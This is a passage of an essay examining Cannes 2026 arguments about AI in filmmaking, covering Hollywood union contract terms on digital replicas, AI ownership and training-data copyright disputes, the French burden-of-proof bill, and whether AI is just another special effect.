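Del Toro rejects the fourth premise. Ofelia, the heroine he held up as an example that same day, dies for her defiance. People sometimes fight without expecting to win, to delay a loss, get better terms or avoid taking part in something they think is wrong. Moore could answer that film crews have rent to pay and that symbolic resistance doesn't earn them a living. This is a fair objection, but only if the fight is in fact hopeless.

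Predicting that resistance to AI will fail can also help make it fail. A strike works only if enough people expect it to achieve something, so a union would bargain badly if all its members believed Moore. People who profit from AI have an obvious reason to spread that belief. In September, Tangermann (2026) reported in *Gal Godot Starring in Heavily AI-Generated Movie About the Glories of Bitcoin* that the actress Gal Gadot also considers refusing AI futile. Her part in the film gives her an interest in that view. This does not make her wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence beyond her confidence.

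### Stopping AI, refusing it and bargaining over it

Moore did not say what she meant by fighting AI. Some people want generative AI gone altogether. Others, like del Toro, want to keep it out of their own work. Unions mostly want a say in how employers use it and what they pay.

Moore's prediction that fighting AI is a losing battle is strongest if the goal is to abolish it. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, an analysis of the actors' latest contract, says that no union could negotiate an outright ban. Even if one could, the ban would apply only to the companies that signed the contract. Governments could do more, but they would have to restrict software that people use for many purposes besides film.

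Refusing to use AI is harder to describe as a lost battle. Nobody can stop del Toro from making a film without it, although a financier can decline to pay for the film. Whether people with less power can refuse and still find work depends partly on what their union has won for its members, and writers are better off than actors. The writers' contract bars companies from requiring writers to use AI, but an actor who refuses to let a producer create a digital replica can lose the job. In *A.I. Consent* (2024), a bulletin for members, SAG-AFTRA answers the question of whether a producer may refuse to hire such an actor: "The short answer is yes."

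Moore's prediction is weakest on labor bargaining. When she spoke, Hollywood's writers and actors had already fought over AI once and won some concessions. The writers had ratified a second contract with AI terms 18 days earlier, and the actors had reached a new tentative deal ten days earlier.

### What the 2023 strikes won

Writers went on strike in May 2023, and actors joined them in July. The actors stayed out for 118 days, in their first film and television strike since 1980. Streaming pay and AI were both major issues. According to the Authors Guild, an organisation of American writers, the studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and then use the scans for any purpose. The studios denied during the strike that they had proposed this. The Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important Safeguards for Actors Around AI Use* describes the rules the actors'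 union got instead on consent and payment for digital replicas. The actors ratified the contract on 5 December 2023 with 78% in favour.

For most uses of a replica, a producer now had to give the actor a "reasonably specific description" and get consent that the actor signed or initialled separately. The union won less on synthetic performers. A producer who wanted one had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024). The producer also needed an actor's consent if they prompted an AI system with the actor's name and facial features and the resulting character had that actor's recognisable eyes or nose, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Gains*.

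The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the screenwriters' union, concentrated on credit and fees. Under its 2023 contract, AI is not a writer and its output is not "literary material", the contract's term for a writer's work. Without this rule, a studio could generate a screenplay, hand it to a writer and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite. The contract instead treats that writer as the script's first writer, according to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The company must also disclose whether any material it supplies came from AI.

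### What the 2026 agreements added

The unions kept these terms in 2026 and added to them. The table compares the two rounds. It draws on the WGA's summary of its contract and, for the actors, the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

| Issue | 2023 contracts | 2026 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas made without a scan | Unclear whether the full protections applied | The full protections apply to replicas made from footage of the actor shot for the film |
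| Replicas the producer did not make | Consent needed, pay open to negotiation | Consent, at least the daily minimum rate, and residuals (payments for reuse) where a live performance would earn them |
| Dubbing with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that begin shooting on or after 1 July 2027 |
| Replicas during a strike | No specific ban | Banned where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
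| Synthetic performers | Notice and bargaining | Also a test of "significant additional value", with damages if a producer breaks the rules |
| Licensing scripts or performances to train AI | No duty to notify the union of a licence | Written notice, and talks if the union asks, including about payment |

The strike rule may prove the most important for the unions. Actors have power in a strike because production stops without them, and a studio that could carry on with their replicas would have much less reason to settle.

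The dubbing rule reverses the union's 2023 concession, which left an existing exception for dubbing in place. It also applies to the assistive tools that companies promoted at Cannes, since a program that reproduces an actor's voice in French may be using a digital replica.

The studios promised to strongly favour human performances and said they did not intend to give a human role to a synthetic performer unless it brought "significant additional value" to the film. A producer has to show that value over both a live actor and a replica of a real one. A producer who says a stunt is too dangerous for a person, for example, will have to explain why a replica of a stunt performer wouldn't do. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that replicas and synthetics can do much the same things, but a replica belongs to somebody who can refuse and has to be paid.

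The rule has obvious weaknesses. The contract does not define "significant additional value". Many people had expected the union to ask for a "Tilly Tax", a payment into a fund equal to what a human actor would have earned, but two studio sources told TheWrap that the studios would not consider it. Crabtree-Ireland hopes that delay and uncertainty will discourage producers, since he expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month. A delay of that length might deter a television series with a tight schedule but would do little to deter a studio that plans a film two years ahead. The definition of a synthetic also excludes any character with a human voice, so a producer could avoid this test by hiring one voice actor and generating the face and body.

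Members of both unions ratified the deals. WGA (2026) announced on 24 April that the writers had voted 4,282 to 456 in favour, or 90.38%. According to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract*, 4,738 of more than 11,000 members voted, compared with about 9,000 in 2023. The actors approved their deal by 91.42% on a turnout of only 19.25%, as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reported in early June. The votes also covered wages, health insurance and, for the actors, a merger of pension plans, so they are weak evidence of what members think of the AI terms.

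### Is bargaining a way of working with AI?

Moore could reply that none of this was a fight against AI. The contracts set out when a studio may use a replica, what it owes the actor, and when a writer may use a chatbot, but they do not abolish anything. A speaker in LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* described the 2023 rule on writers' own use of AI as "us being open to the future", but added that every writer he knew loathed the technology. By this account, the unions found ways to work with AI, as Moore recommends, and her "probably not" was a call to do more of this.

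This reading of Moore is reasonable and probably the most charitable, but it changes her argument considerably. If working with AI includes a 118-day strike over the terms, she is no longer advising people to avoid confrontation, and she would have to drop her claim that "against-ness breeds against-ness." The actors' 2023 strike ended in a contract with rules that the studios had not previously accepted.

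The 2026 talks give the phrase slightly more support. Both unions improved their terms without a strike, and the studios praised the actors' leaders for their "commitment to partnership". But the unions had shut down production less than three years earlier, and the outcome doesn't show how much of the improvement came from goodwill and how much from the studios' wish to avoid another strike.

A better argument for Moore's pessimism is that the unions may be winning terms that will matter less and less. The contracts bind only the producers who signed them. A company that makes films entirely with AI and hires no union members owes the unions nothing, and if audiences like its films, the studios will want the same savings. The new agreements also last until 2030, a year longer than usual, which is a long time given how quickly video generators improve. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment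 lawyer, sees the duty to bargain over each synthetic performer as a partial answer, because it lets the two sides respond to the technology on real projects before the next contract. The writers have no equivalent power over AI training. They can ask to discuss a licence, but the contract does not let them veto it or guarantee them any money. If the unions lose, it will probably be because work moved to places where their contracts don't apply, and the gains so far do not rule that out.

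### "Nothing to fear" and "probably not"

The sarcastic user on X had a point. Moore thinks the film industry probably has too little protection from AI, but it is hard to see why it needs any if there is nothing to fear.

Moore's two remarks are consistent if they are about different things. She based her reassurance on the soul, so it concerns art. She may have meant only that people will go on making art that a machine cannot. Her remark about protection concerns jobs, pay and control over one's own face. A person can believe both that great acting will survive and that many actors will lose their living.

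But Moore's broader claim is false, because much paid work in film doesn't call for the soul in her sense. A director may only want a background actor to look ordinary while walking past a café window, and a studio can replace that actor without replicating what Moore thinks is irreplaceable. The same is true of an assistant who removes wires from shots or a voice actor who dubs minor characters. All of them have more to fear than Moore, who is an established star.

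## Who owns AI and whose work it learns from

### Laverty's answer to Moore

Paul Laverty, the Scottish screenwriter on the jury, spoke right after Moore and turned from what AI can do to who controls it. "Who owns these great corporations?" he asked. He named Peter Thiel, the American technology investor, who in Laverty's view does not care about equality. Owners "decide on the algorithms that affect our lives in the deepest way", he said, and then expect everyone else to accept the result. He complained about what data centres do to water supplies and local people, and concluded that everyone must demand AI that is "more transparent and democratic", according to No Film School.

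AFP's *'Shame on Hollywood'* (2026) connected these remarks with Meta's new sponsorship of the festival, though neither AFP nor No Film School quotes Laverty mentioning Meta. The festival's own account of the press conference quotes Moore on AI but Laverty only on the festival poster and Gaza, possibly because it gives each juror just a few lines.

Laverty's answer can be expanded into an argument. A handful of companies own the most influential AI systems and decide what the systems learn from, what they refuse to make, what they cost and who may use them. These decisions affect many people who never agreed to them, such as residents of a town that shares its water with a data centre. People should have some control over decisions that affect them this deeply, so the public should be able to see what AI companies do and overrule them where necessary.

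Ownership of AI is concentrated. According to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Festival speaker spotlight*, a small number of companies control much of the computing power and data behind the most influential systems, without any explicit democratic mandate. Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, is a poor example because he left the board of its parent company, Meta, in 2022. Mark Zuckerberg would have been a better one, because his special shares give him most of the votes at Meta and the other shareholders cannot remove him. Laverty's complaint that the owners are mostly right-wing libertarians is also beside the point, because the public would have no way to overrule them whatever their politics.

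Film Stories' *Cannes 2026 and the unanswered question about AI in cinema* (2026) gives an example from the film business. David Ellison's company, Skydance, bought the studio Paramount in 2025, and Ellison wants Paramount to "embrace AI" to cut costs. His father is Larry Ellison of Oracle, which runs data centres for AI companies, so one family has money in both a major studio and the computers that AI runs on. In a similar case, Hollywood's biggest studios owned cinema chains until a 1948 US Supreme Court ruling led them to sell. Laverty did not explain what democratic control of AI would involve, but limits on ownership are one possibility.

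The downloadable generators from Tencent and Alibaba weaken his argument somewhat, because their makers can no longer raise the price or withdraw them. But users still cannot see what data the companies trained them on, and very few could afford to train a replacement. Filmmakers who rely on a company's online service have even less control, as Sora's users had no say when OpenAI discontinued it.

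Figures for water use are old. The AI Now Institute's *Predatory Delay and Other Myths of Sustainable AI* (2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-3, a text model from 2020, evaporated 700,000 litres of fresh water, a little over a quarter of an Olympic swimming pool. That estimate is a poor guide to the water use of a video generator in 2026, which needs far more computing for each result. Laverty did not mention electricity, but the same complaint applies to it. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Filmmaking can account for only a tiny part of that use, so the environmental case is much stronger against the AI industry as a whole than against any one film. It is strongest where a data centre competes with residents for a limited supply.

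These objections apply whether or not AI can make art. Laverty would still ask who owned a generator that produced a masterpiece, and del Toro would not be satisfied even if the public fully controlled it. Laverty's argument is more directly relevant to Moore's advice, because working with AI usually means becoming the customer of a large company, and Moore did not discuss who would set the terms.

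### Why one remedy is not enough

Laverty's complaint is about power. Artists more often complain that companies trained AI on their work without permission, or that somebody used AI to copy a performer's face or voice. A single video can provoke all of these complaints. Dawn's *French cinema stars warn AI is 'plundering' industry* (2026) reported that Hollywood companies accused Seedance 2.0, a video generator from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, of infringing copyright in February 2026, after a clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt went viral. The studios own films the software may have learned from, but Cruise and Pitt have their own reasons to object to the use of their faces.

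If the studios sold ByteDance a licence to train on their films, they would have no further complaint about training. The two actors could still object to the fight, because permission to train on a film does not automatically include permission to put its stars in a new one. The licence fee would go to the studios, which usually own the copyright, and the American actors' new contract does not guarantee performers a share.

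Licensing could concentrate power further. Meta can afford to license a studio's entire archive and a small company cannot, so requiring every developer to pay might leave AI development to the companies that worry Laverty most. A consent system like the one Flawless offers actors can protect their performances without settling who owns the software. Public ownership would not guarantee consent either, since a government could train its own generator on existing films without permission.

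### What the artists' campaigns asked for

The American campaign "Stealing Isn't Innovation" is mainly about AI training. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creators, unions and industry groups, launched it in January 2026 with about 700 signatories and soon had more than 800. The signatories include the actors Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the band R.E.M. and Vince Gilligan, who created "Breaking Bad". No Film School's *Stealing Isn't Innovation* lists the actors' and writers' unions, the recording industry's trade association and the union for American football players among the organisations involved.

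The campaign, which headlines called "anti-AI", made a moderate request. It asked technology companies to pursue licensing deals and partnerships with creators, and acknowledged that some had already obtained their material responsibly, according to TheWrap's *Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett Among 800 Creatives Condemning Big Tech*. "It is possible to have it all," it said, meaning both fast-developing AI and respect for creators' rights. Del Toro would not accept this compromise, because he objects to generated images even when everyone involved has been paid.

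The campaign's language was much harsher than its request. PetaPixel's *Hollywood Stars and Visual Artists Kickstart Anti-AI Campaign* (2026) quotes the campaign's statement, which accused Big Tech of trying to change the law "so they can keep stealing American artistry". The word "stealing" is open to argument as a moral judgement, but it was premature as a description of American law, because two federal judges had by then ruled in favour of AI companies that trained on books. In June, Blanchett and other Hollywood figures took their case to Europe, as AFP's *Hollywood powerhouses bring AI fight to Europe* (2026) reported.

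The French protest was more about faces and voices. In February 2026, days before the César awards, France's equivalent of the Oscars, some 4,000 actors and filmmakers signed an open letter in the newspaper Le Parisien. They included Swann Arlaud, Bérénice Bejo and Karine Viard. The signatories acknowledged that AI was extremely valuable in some professions but called it a "devouring hydra" for artists. They said unauthorised voice cloning was becoming common. Dawn adds that eight French voice actors had sent formal notices to two American companies in January for cloning their voices.

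In the letter's most telling example, an actor had recently been offered €250 to let AI use his image in a commercial for a large French company, replacing two days of filming. The letter said that hundreds of less established performers cannot afford to refuse such contracts. A law that only required consent would not help them, because they do consent. They also need a minimum rate, which the American union has won for many uses of digital replicas.

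The signatories asked politicians, rather than companies, to act. They wanted urgent, "ambitious" regulation so that AI could coexist with artists' work and copyright, according to Adami's *IA : 4000 comédiennes et comédiens tirent la sonnette d'alarme* (2026). Adami, which collects royalties for French performers, supported the letter.

### The French bill on burden of proof

A bill on copyright was already before the French parliament. Senator Laure Darcos introduced it in December 2025, after talks between AI companies and copyright holders failed. Dreyfus' *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026), a law firm's explanation of the bill, points out that it changes only the rules of evidence and creates no new property right.

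The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026) would make it easier to prove that an AI company used a creator's work. If a generator produces shots that look remarkably like a French director's film, the director must show that the company used the film to sue successfully, but only the company knows what it used. Under the bill, if some clue made the use plausible, the court would presume that it happened unless the company proved otherwise. The clue could come from how the company developed or released the system, or from the system's output. The bill covers only civil disputes and would apply to cases already under way. The director could still lose, because European law lets companies mine works for data in some circumstances, and the court would have to decide whether this use was lawful.

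Opponents in the National Assembly, the lower house, criticized the standard of proof. Thevenot (2026), in *Amendement N°AC15*, called a single clue too little and proposed requiring several serious clues that agree with one another. This is a reasonable concern if the only clue is a similar style, since a program could have learned the style from imitators. Maillard (2026), in *Amendement N° 25*, objected that the law obliges companies to destroy the copies they mine, which leaves them unable to prove what they used. A company can delete its copy of a film and still keep a list of titles, although a collection of billions of images scraped from the web may contain stills from the film without its name. Maillard (2026), in *Amendement N° 26*, also proposed exempting companies from the presumption if they have a collective agreement with copyright holders, which would give them a reason to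 negotiate.

Journal du Net's opinion piece *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) warned of more lawsuits and harm to French AI companies. Mistral, the best-known of these companies, and the trade body Afnum oppose the bill, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). Boero's *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (2026) noted that the industry has also warned that some models might leave France, without naming any.

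The bill has still not become law. The Senate passed it unanimously on 8 April 2026, after an opinion from the Conseil d'État, the state's legal adviser, according to *De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition* (2026). In June the president's party proposed more than 100 amendments to its single article. Adami's *IA : qui veut empêcher la protection des artistes ?* (2026) called this obstruction, and the Assembly ran out of time before it reached the bill. In November the Socialists put the bill on the agenda for the day reserved for their own proposals. A committee approved a compromise on 18 November, according to Burnod's *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* (2026), but the far-right National Rally then submitted its own amendments to slow the bill down. The Assembly ran out of time again on 19 November, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*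 (2026). Even if the bill passes, it will not help the actor with the €250 offer, because the identity of the face in that case is not disputed.

### What Meta trained on

Meta has disclosed little about how it trained its image and video models. In 2023 it said that it had trained the models behind its new AI features partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts, including photos. When it presented Movie Gen, a video generator, in 2024, it said the training data was a mixture of licensed and publicly available material. Anyone can view publicly available material, but its owner may not have given permission to copy it. Without a list of the training material, a director cannot find out whether a particular film was included. Strike 3 Holdings, which produces pornographic films, alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that Meta had downloaded its films to train AI, which Meta denied.

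Much more is known about books, because thirteen authors sued Meta over its text model, Llama, in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Meta had downloaded their books from "shadow libraries", websites that offer books free regardless of copyright. It had first tried to license books from publishers but gave up when this proved harder than expected, according to the US Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025).

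Meta relied on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original. On 25 June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on the authors' books was fair use because these authors had not produced good evidence of harm. According to *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025), he also wrote that "in many circumstances" such training will be illegal and that companies will generally need to pay. Chhabria thought that plaintiffs with a better case could show that AI floods the market with competing works, known as market dilution.

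Parts of the dispute continue. Meta used BitTorrent, where people who download a file usually also upload pieces of it to others. The authors therefore accuse Meta of distributing their books and helping other people copy them, according to MLex. A hearing on the distribution claim is due on 25 February 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026). In June 2026 the authors also asked for permission to appeal the fair-use ruling. The first trial, in a related case brought by the magazine publisher Entrepreneur Media, is set for 3 May 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026).

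A hearing over magazines gives some support to Laverty's demand for transparency. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reported that Meta had disclosed only nine issues used in training over a 17-year period, and that the judge said this seemed "rather fanciful to me". An individual artist has little chance of finding out what Meta used if a federal judge struggles to do so.

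### The companies' defence

The companies have a better case than the word "theft" suggests. Developers normally want a model to learn patterns from many works instead of reproducing any one of them. Meta trained Llama further to stop it from repeating long passages. Two days before the Meta ruling, Judge William Alsup had likewise found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use. He compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write. Chhabria rejected the comparison because no schoolchild can turn out countless competing books. Alsup's ruling did not excuse Anthropic for keeping a library of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that part of the case.

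Licensing is also difficult when a model needs billions of images, many by people nobody can trace. This is a weaker excuse for not licensing films from major studios, whose owners are easy to find. Companies do make deals when it suits them. AFP's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026) reported that by July 2026 Hollywood was forming partnerships with AI start-ups. These deals show that paying is sometimes practical, but not that the law requires it. In the Meta case, Chhabria refused to count lost licence fees as harm, because authors are owed a fee only if the training was not fair use.

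### What follows for a film made with Meta's tools

The ruling on Llama concerned books and a text model, so it settles very little about a film such as Soderbergh's. Ballard Spahr (2025), an American law firm, expects future plaintiffs to adapt their claims to the kind of work, including film and photographs, and to its market. For video, that might mean showing that producers who once bought stock footage of a rose now generate it with AI. Meta's conduct with books is a reason to ask what it trained its video models on, but it is not evidence that it trained them on pirated films.

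A director who uses a generator is also in a different legal position from the company that trained it. For the finished film, the copyright question is usually whether its images copy a substantial part of a particular protected work. A generated image of a rose probably does not, even if the generator was trained on thousands of photographs of roses without permission.

Someone who believes that Meta took artists' work unfairly can reasonably object to a filmmaker who benefits from it by using Meta's tool, much as people object to sweatshop clothes even when they are sold legally. But to apply that objection to a particular film, they would need to know more about the training data than Meta has revealed. Laverty's complaint does not depend on the data, because a respected director who shows what Meta's tools can do adds to the company's influence in film even if Meta licensed every image.

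## Whether AI is just another special effect

### Jackson's remarks and his condition

On 13 May, the day after Laverty asked who owns AI, Peter Jackson gave a public talk at Cannes about his career. New techniques have served him well. He co-founded Wētā FX, one of the world's largest effects companies, and used it to make "The Lord of the Rings". When the talk turned to AI in film, he said that he did not dislike it at all. "It's no different from other special effects," he said, according to No Film School's *Is AI Basically Like Special Effects?*

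Jackson approved of AI only for making films. Ali Khan (2026), in *Peter Jackson on AI, Gollum’s Oscar Chances, & Stepped Back From Directing*, quotes him as saying that AI is "going to destroy the world". In filmmaking, though, he considered it a tool like any other and thought the results would depend on the imagination and originality of the person giving the instructions. DW reported that he expected some people to make great films with it and others to make films that "will be crap".

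Jackson's one condition was that filmmakers must protect actors' rights. He had no objection to an AI duplicate of "Indiana Jones or anybody else" as long as the filmmakers had licensed the rights from the person on screen. He compared such a licence to buying the rights to a book or getting permission to use a song. He said the trouble starts "when people's likenesses get stolen and usurped". Festival de Cannes' *Rendez-vous with (the brilliant) Peter Jackson* gives a shorter version, in which he says that consent is the most important thing and that he is "not worried about AI". It omits his remark about the destruction of the world, so he seems calmer than he was.

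Frémaux had made a similar comparison as a joke two days earlier. Newsday reported that when a reporter asked him about AI, he replied that he had heard James Cameron used special effects for "Avatar". The joke doesn't mean he shares Jackson's view, because he also said that AI requires legislation, which hardly anyone demands for special effects. Screen Daily reported that he compared AI, more seriously, to an electric bike, which a person can ride only after learning to ride a normal one.

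Darren Aronofsky reached a conclusion close to Jackson's, but his reasoning seems to be that the art lies in the story, so a change of tools leaves it intact. At the symposium where he called storytelling his art, he said that people will always be able to tell stories and that "it may even be easier" with AI, according to TheWrap.

His studio, Primordial Soup, has put this into practice with "On This Day… 1776", a series of short films about life during the American Revolution. AI generated the pictures, and human actors supplied the voices. Some reviewers dismissed the series as slop, and TheWrap describes the reaction among creative people as divisive. A badly received series does not refute Aronofsky, since directors can tell stories badly with any tool. But his view fits directors much better than the people they hire. A scenic painter's art is the painting, so if a program paints the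 backdrop, the painter loses the chance to practice that art, even if the story survives.

### The comparison as an argument

Jackson made his comparison in a sentence or two and did not argue for it. Stated precisely, the comparison is that AI, like computer graphics, makes images that no camera recorded, so the same standards should apply to both. Both do make such images, but the conclusion follows only if AI does not differ from computer graphics in a way the standards should account for.

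Critics of AI say it differs from earlier effects in who decides the details of an image, what the tool was built from, how many people it replaces and whether viewers can tell. Where earlier effects raised the same problem, Jackson can fairly ask why people accepted it then and object to it now.

### Who decides the details

Del Toro's complaint that nobody chose what is in a generated image also applies to a good deal of computer graphics. In 1982 the makers of "Star Trek II" used a mathematical formula to produce a range of mountains, and no artist shaped each peak. A better example is Jackson's own "The Lord of the Rings", for which the programmer Stephen Regelous wrote Massive, software that animates crowds in the battle scenes. Animators gave each digital soldier a set of rules and a library of recorded movements, and the program determined who struck whom, so nobody planned the death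 of a particular orc at the back of the crowd.

AI image generators still differ from Massive in how much control they give users. The people who ran Massive had set its rules, so if the orcs moved too slowly, they could change the speed and keep the rest of the battle. An image generator's behavior comes from its training, and no one can list the rules it follows. A user who rewrites the prompt to fix one soldier may get a different army. Newer tools reduce this problem by letting users repaint part of a picture or supply a sketch for the program to follow. Effects artists who use AI this way, for one element of a shot that they control, are working much as they did before. Someone who types a sentence and accepts the whole shot leaves far more decisions to the program than anyone at Wētā did.

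### What the tool was built from

Earlier effects also raised the problem of stolen likenesses. The actor Crispin Glover did not return for "Back to the Future Part II" in 1989, so the producers made another actor look like him with prosthetics based on a mould of his face from the first film. Glover sued, and the producers settled. Jackson's condition would have protected Glover, and it works equally well for prosthetics, computer graphics and AI.

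The condition does not cover how AI models are trained. Effects companies have generally built their digital creatures from material they made, bought or photographed for the job, as Wētā did when it based Gollum on Andy Serkis's performance. Companies train image generators on other people's pictures, often without permission, so a generated dragon may use no actor's face but still draw heavily on the work of illustrators who were not paid for it.

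Jackson's own comparisons leave him open to an objection. If a filmmaker needs permission to adapt a novel or play a song, an illustrator could reasonably ask why a developer needs none to use a painting. Jackson could answer that effects artists also learn from work they did not pay to copy. He saw "King Kong" on television when he was eight or nine, decided that night to make films, and later remade it. But what he learned from the film did not let thousands of strangers produce images of gorillas on demand. The American judge in the case about Meta's text model rejected a similar comparison with schoolchildren for much the same reason.

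The comparison with special effects fails most clearly here because of how companies have gathered their training data. The objection would not apply to a generator trained entirely on licensed pictures.

### How many people it replaces

Computer graphics put people out of work too. Phil Tippett had prepared to animate the dinosaurs of "Jurassic Park" with physical models. When he saw the first digital tests, he said, "I think I'm extinct." He stayed on to supervise the dinosaurs' movement, and his team built jointed models wired to a computer so that animators used to working by hand could pose the digital dinosaurs.

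Tippett's animators could find work in digital effects because the new methods needed a lot of labour. Over the next decades the effects credits of large films grew to hundreds of names. Jackson told his audience at Cannes that after "The Frighteners" he wanted a project that would let him keep working with his effects teams, and that this led him to "The Lord of the Rings".

AI may not create work on that scale, because producers want it largely for the labour it saves. The French director Xavier Gens told the Reuters reporters Halliwell and Murray at Cannes that he could now do the effects for his shark film "Under Paris" in three months instead of a year, at half the cost. Much of an effects budget is wages, so cutting it means less work for the people computer graphics brought into the industry, unless cheaper effects lead to many more films. That may happen, but neither Gens nor Jackson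 offered evidence that it will.

Film Stories notes that Jackson, Cameron and George Miller, the director of "Mad Max", have all expressed this relaxed view of AI, and that such veterans are less exposed to the job losses. They may be right about what AI is, but their calm is poor evidence of how it will affect a 25-year-old compositor, whose job is to blend the separate parts of an effects shot into one picture.

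### Whether viewers can tell

Frémaux called "Apocalypse Now", Francis Ford Coppola's 1979 film about the Vietnam War, the last "organic" film, because the number of helicopters on the screen "was the number that was really there". With what came later, he saw "a big danger that these things will turn into a lie".

Coppola's was not literally the last such film, since Werner Herzog had a real steamship hauled over a hill for "Fitzcarraldo" three years later. But Frémaux was right that viewers can no longer learn anything about a shoot by counting the helicopters on screen, and that was true long before AI. In 1994 the makers of "Forrest Gump" showed Tom Hanks shaking hands with President Kennedy and digitally removed the legs of the actor Gary Sinise, who played an amputee. Effects artists take pride in work that nobody notices. If an undetectable image is a lie, then mainstream filmmakers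 have been lying for over thirty years, and Frémaux's point about helicopters applies to digital effects as much as to AI.

In fiction, then, AI adds little to an old problem. A film presented as a record of real events is a harder case because viewers have more reason to treat its images as evidence.

People now also mistake human work for a machine's because of AI, which Jackson complained about in the same talk. He thinks that Serkis never got enough recognition for Gollum, and that with everyone so worried about AI, such a character no longer has "any hope for winning any awards". He called this unfair because Gollum was "a human-generated performance 100% of the way". That is accurate only if the credit is shared with the animators, who created much of Gollum's face by hand while studying film of Serkis.

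This complaint is hard to reconcile with the rest of what Jackson said. If AI were no different from other special effects, it would not matter whether voters confused the two. But he wants them to see that a person acted Gollum and that nobody acts a generated character, which is the difference del Toro cares about. Jackson could keep both opinions by saying that AI is just an effect when it makes a castle or a storm, but not when it replaces a performance.

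### Flawless and the line around assistive AI

People who sell AI to filmmakers make a similar distinction between generative and assistive AI. The best test of that distinction is Flawless, a company run by the director Scott Mann. He became interested in dubbing after he saw a foreign version of "Heist", his 2015 thriller with Robert De Niro, in which the translated lines no longer suited the performances. Flawless alters actors' lip movements to match the translation, so that translators don't have to reword lines to fit the lips, as they often do.

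The published research behind this kind of software, much of it from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany, shows how it can be done:

1. The program tracks the actor's face through a scene and fits a three-dimensional model to it, with separate settings for the shape of the face, the angle of the head, the lighting and the expression.
2. An actor performs the new line, and the program works out the mouth movements that go with it.
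3. It puts those movements into the model of the original face and leaves the head and the lighting as they were.
4. A neural network trained on footage of the same actor turns the result into a realistic mouth, with teeth, skin and stubble.
5. The program blends the new mouth into the original frame.

Mann used the method on his own film "Fall" (2022), about two women stranded at the top of a radio tower. The characters swore too much for the American rating he wanted, and reshooting the scenes would have cost too much. The actresses recorded milder words, and the software redrew their mouths to match. For the American release of the Swedish film "Watch the Skies" in 2025, the cast recorded their own lines again in English.

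The actors in both films took part in the change. Flawless has also built a system in which a producer submits a proposed alteration and the performer can approve or refuse it. Because his product depends on consent, Mann could wear his "Fuck AI" pin and sell AI tools without contradicting himself. He told TheWrap that people in film need to "come together on the right stuff and to fight the wrong stuff", and that they would be wiped out if they ignored AI. He compared AI to the Force in "Star Wars", with a good side and a dark side. The pin also drew attention to his products, and a company whose tools require actors' consent does better when actors are afraid of losing control of their faces.

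Flawless's software also generates new pixels, so the technique alone does not separate acceptable uses of AI from unacceptable ones. The German researchers demonstrated an early version on footage of presidents, making their faces follow another person's expressions. The same program can repair a dubbed film with the actor's approval or make a deepfake without it. Flawless's use is acceptable because it adjusts an existing performance and the performer agrees to it.

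Del Toro also wants a proper discussion to separate generative AI from AI's other functions, and told Halliwell and Murray that it was "very dishonest" to put everything under one name. He and Mann would probably disagree about whether a redrawn mouth counts as generative AI.

The line held up fairly well in an earlier dispute. In January 2025 it emerged that the makers of "The Brutalist" had used AI on the voices of Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones. In *Cannes Market Head Talks Technology Push With New ‘Village Innovation’, AI Summit*, Goodfellow (2025) reported director Brady Corbet's explanation that the sound team had worked with Respeecher, a Ukrainian company, to correct certain vowels and letters in the Hungarian dialogue and had left the English alone. Brody had given the performance, and the software adjusted his accent in a small part of it. He won the Oscar, and Respeecher's chief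 executive, Alex Serdiuk, told Reuters this proved that the Academy had understood what was done. The win doesn't prove that, since voters could have admired Brody's acting without considering the changes to his accent.

The performer's consent still leaves out other people with a stake in the result. A producer may rewrite a line after the shoot without telling the screenwriter, and a developer may have trained its model on artists' pictures without paying them. TheWrap says that assistive tools "don't particularly threaten copyright or creative output", and gives as one example NewHollywood.com, which is working with studios such as Disney on storyboards, accounting and scheduling. Storyboards are creative output too, however, and the artists who draw them would probably disagree.

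### Scorsese's storyboards

In June 2026 Martin Scorsese, the director of "Taxi Driver" and "Goodfellas", announced that he had become an adviser to Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes the image generator FLUX. He endorsed FLUX for making storyboards, the drawings that show a crew how the director plans to shoot a scene.

In his statement, published in Black Forest Labs' *Visual intelligence for cinema*, Scorsese says that he has drawn his own storyboards for 70 years and has always had trouble communicating what he sees in his head. He had recently tried FLUX on one scene and found it "creatively freeing". He says it let him show his production designer, art designer and cinematographer what he had in mind, "for them to build on", and saved time without any loss of craft. He makes the same argument as Jackson, placing FLUX alongside the 3D of "Hugo" and the software that made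 his actors look younger in "The Irishman".

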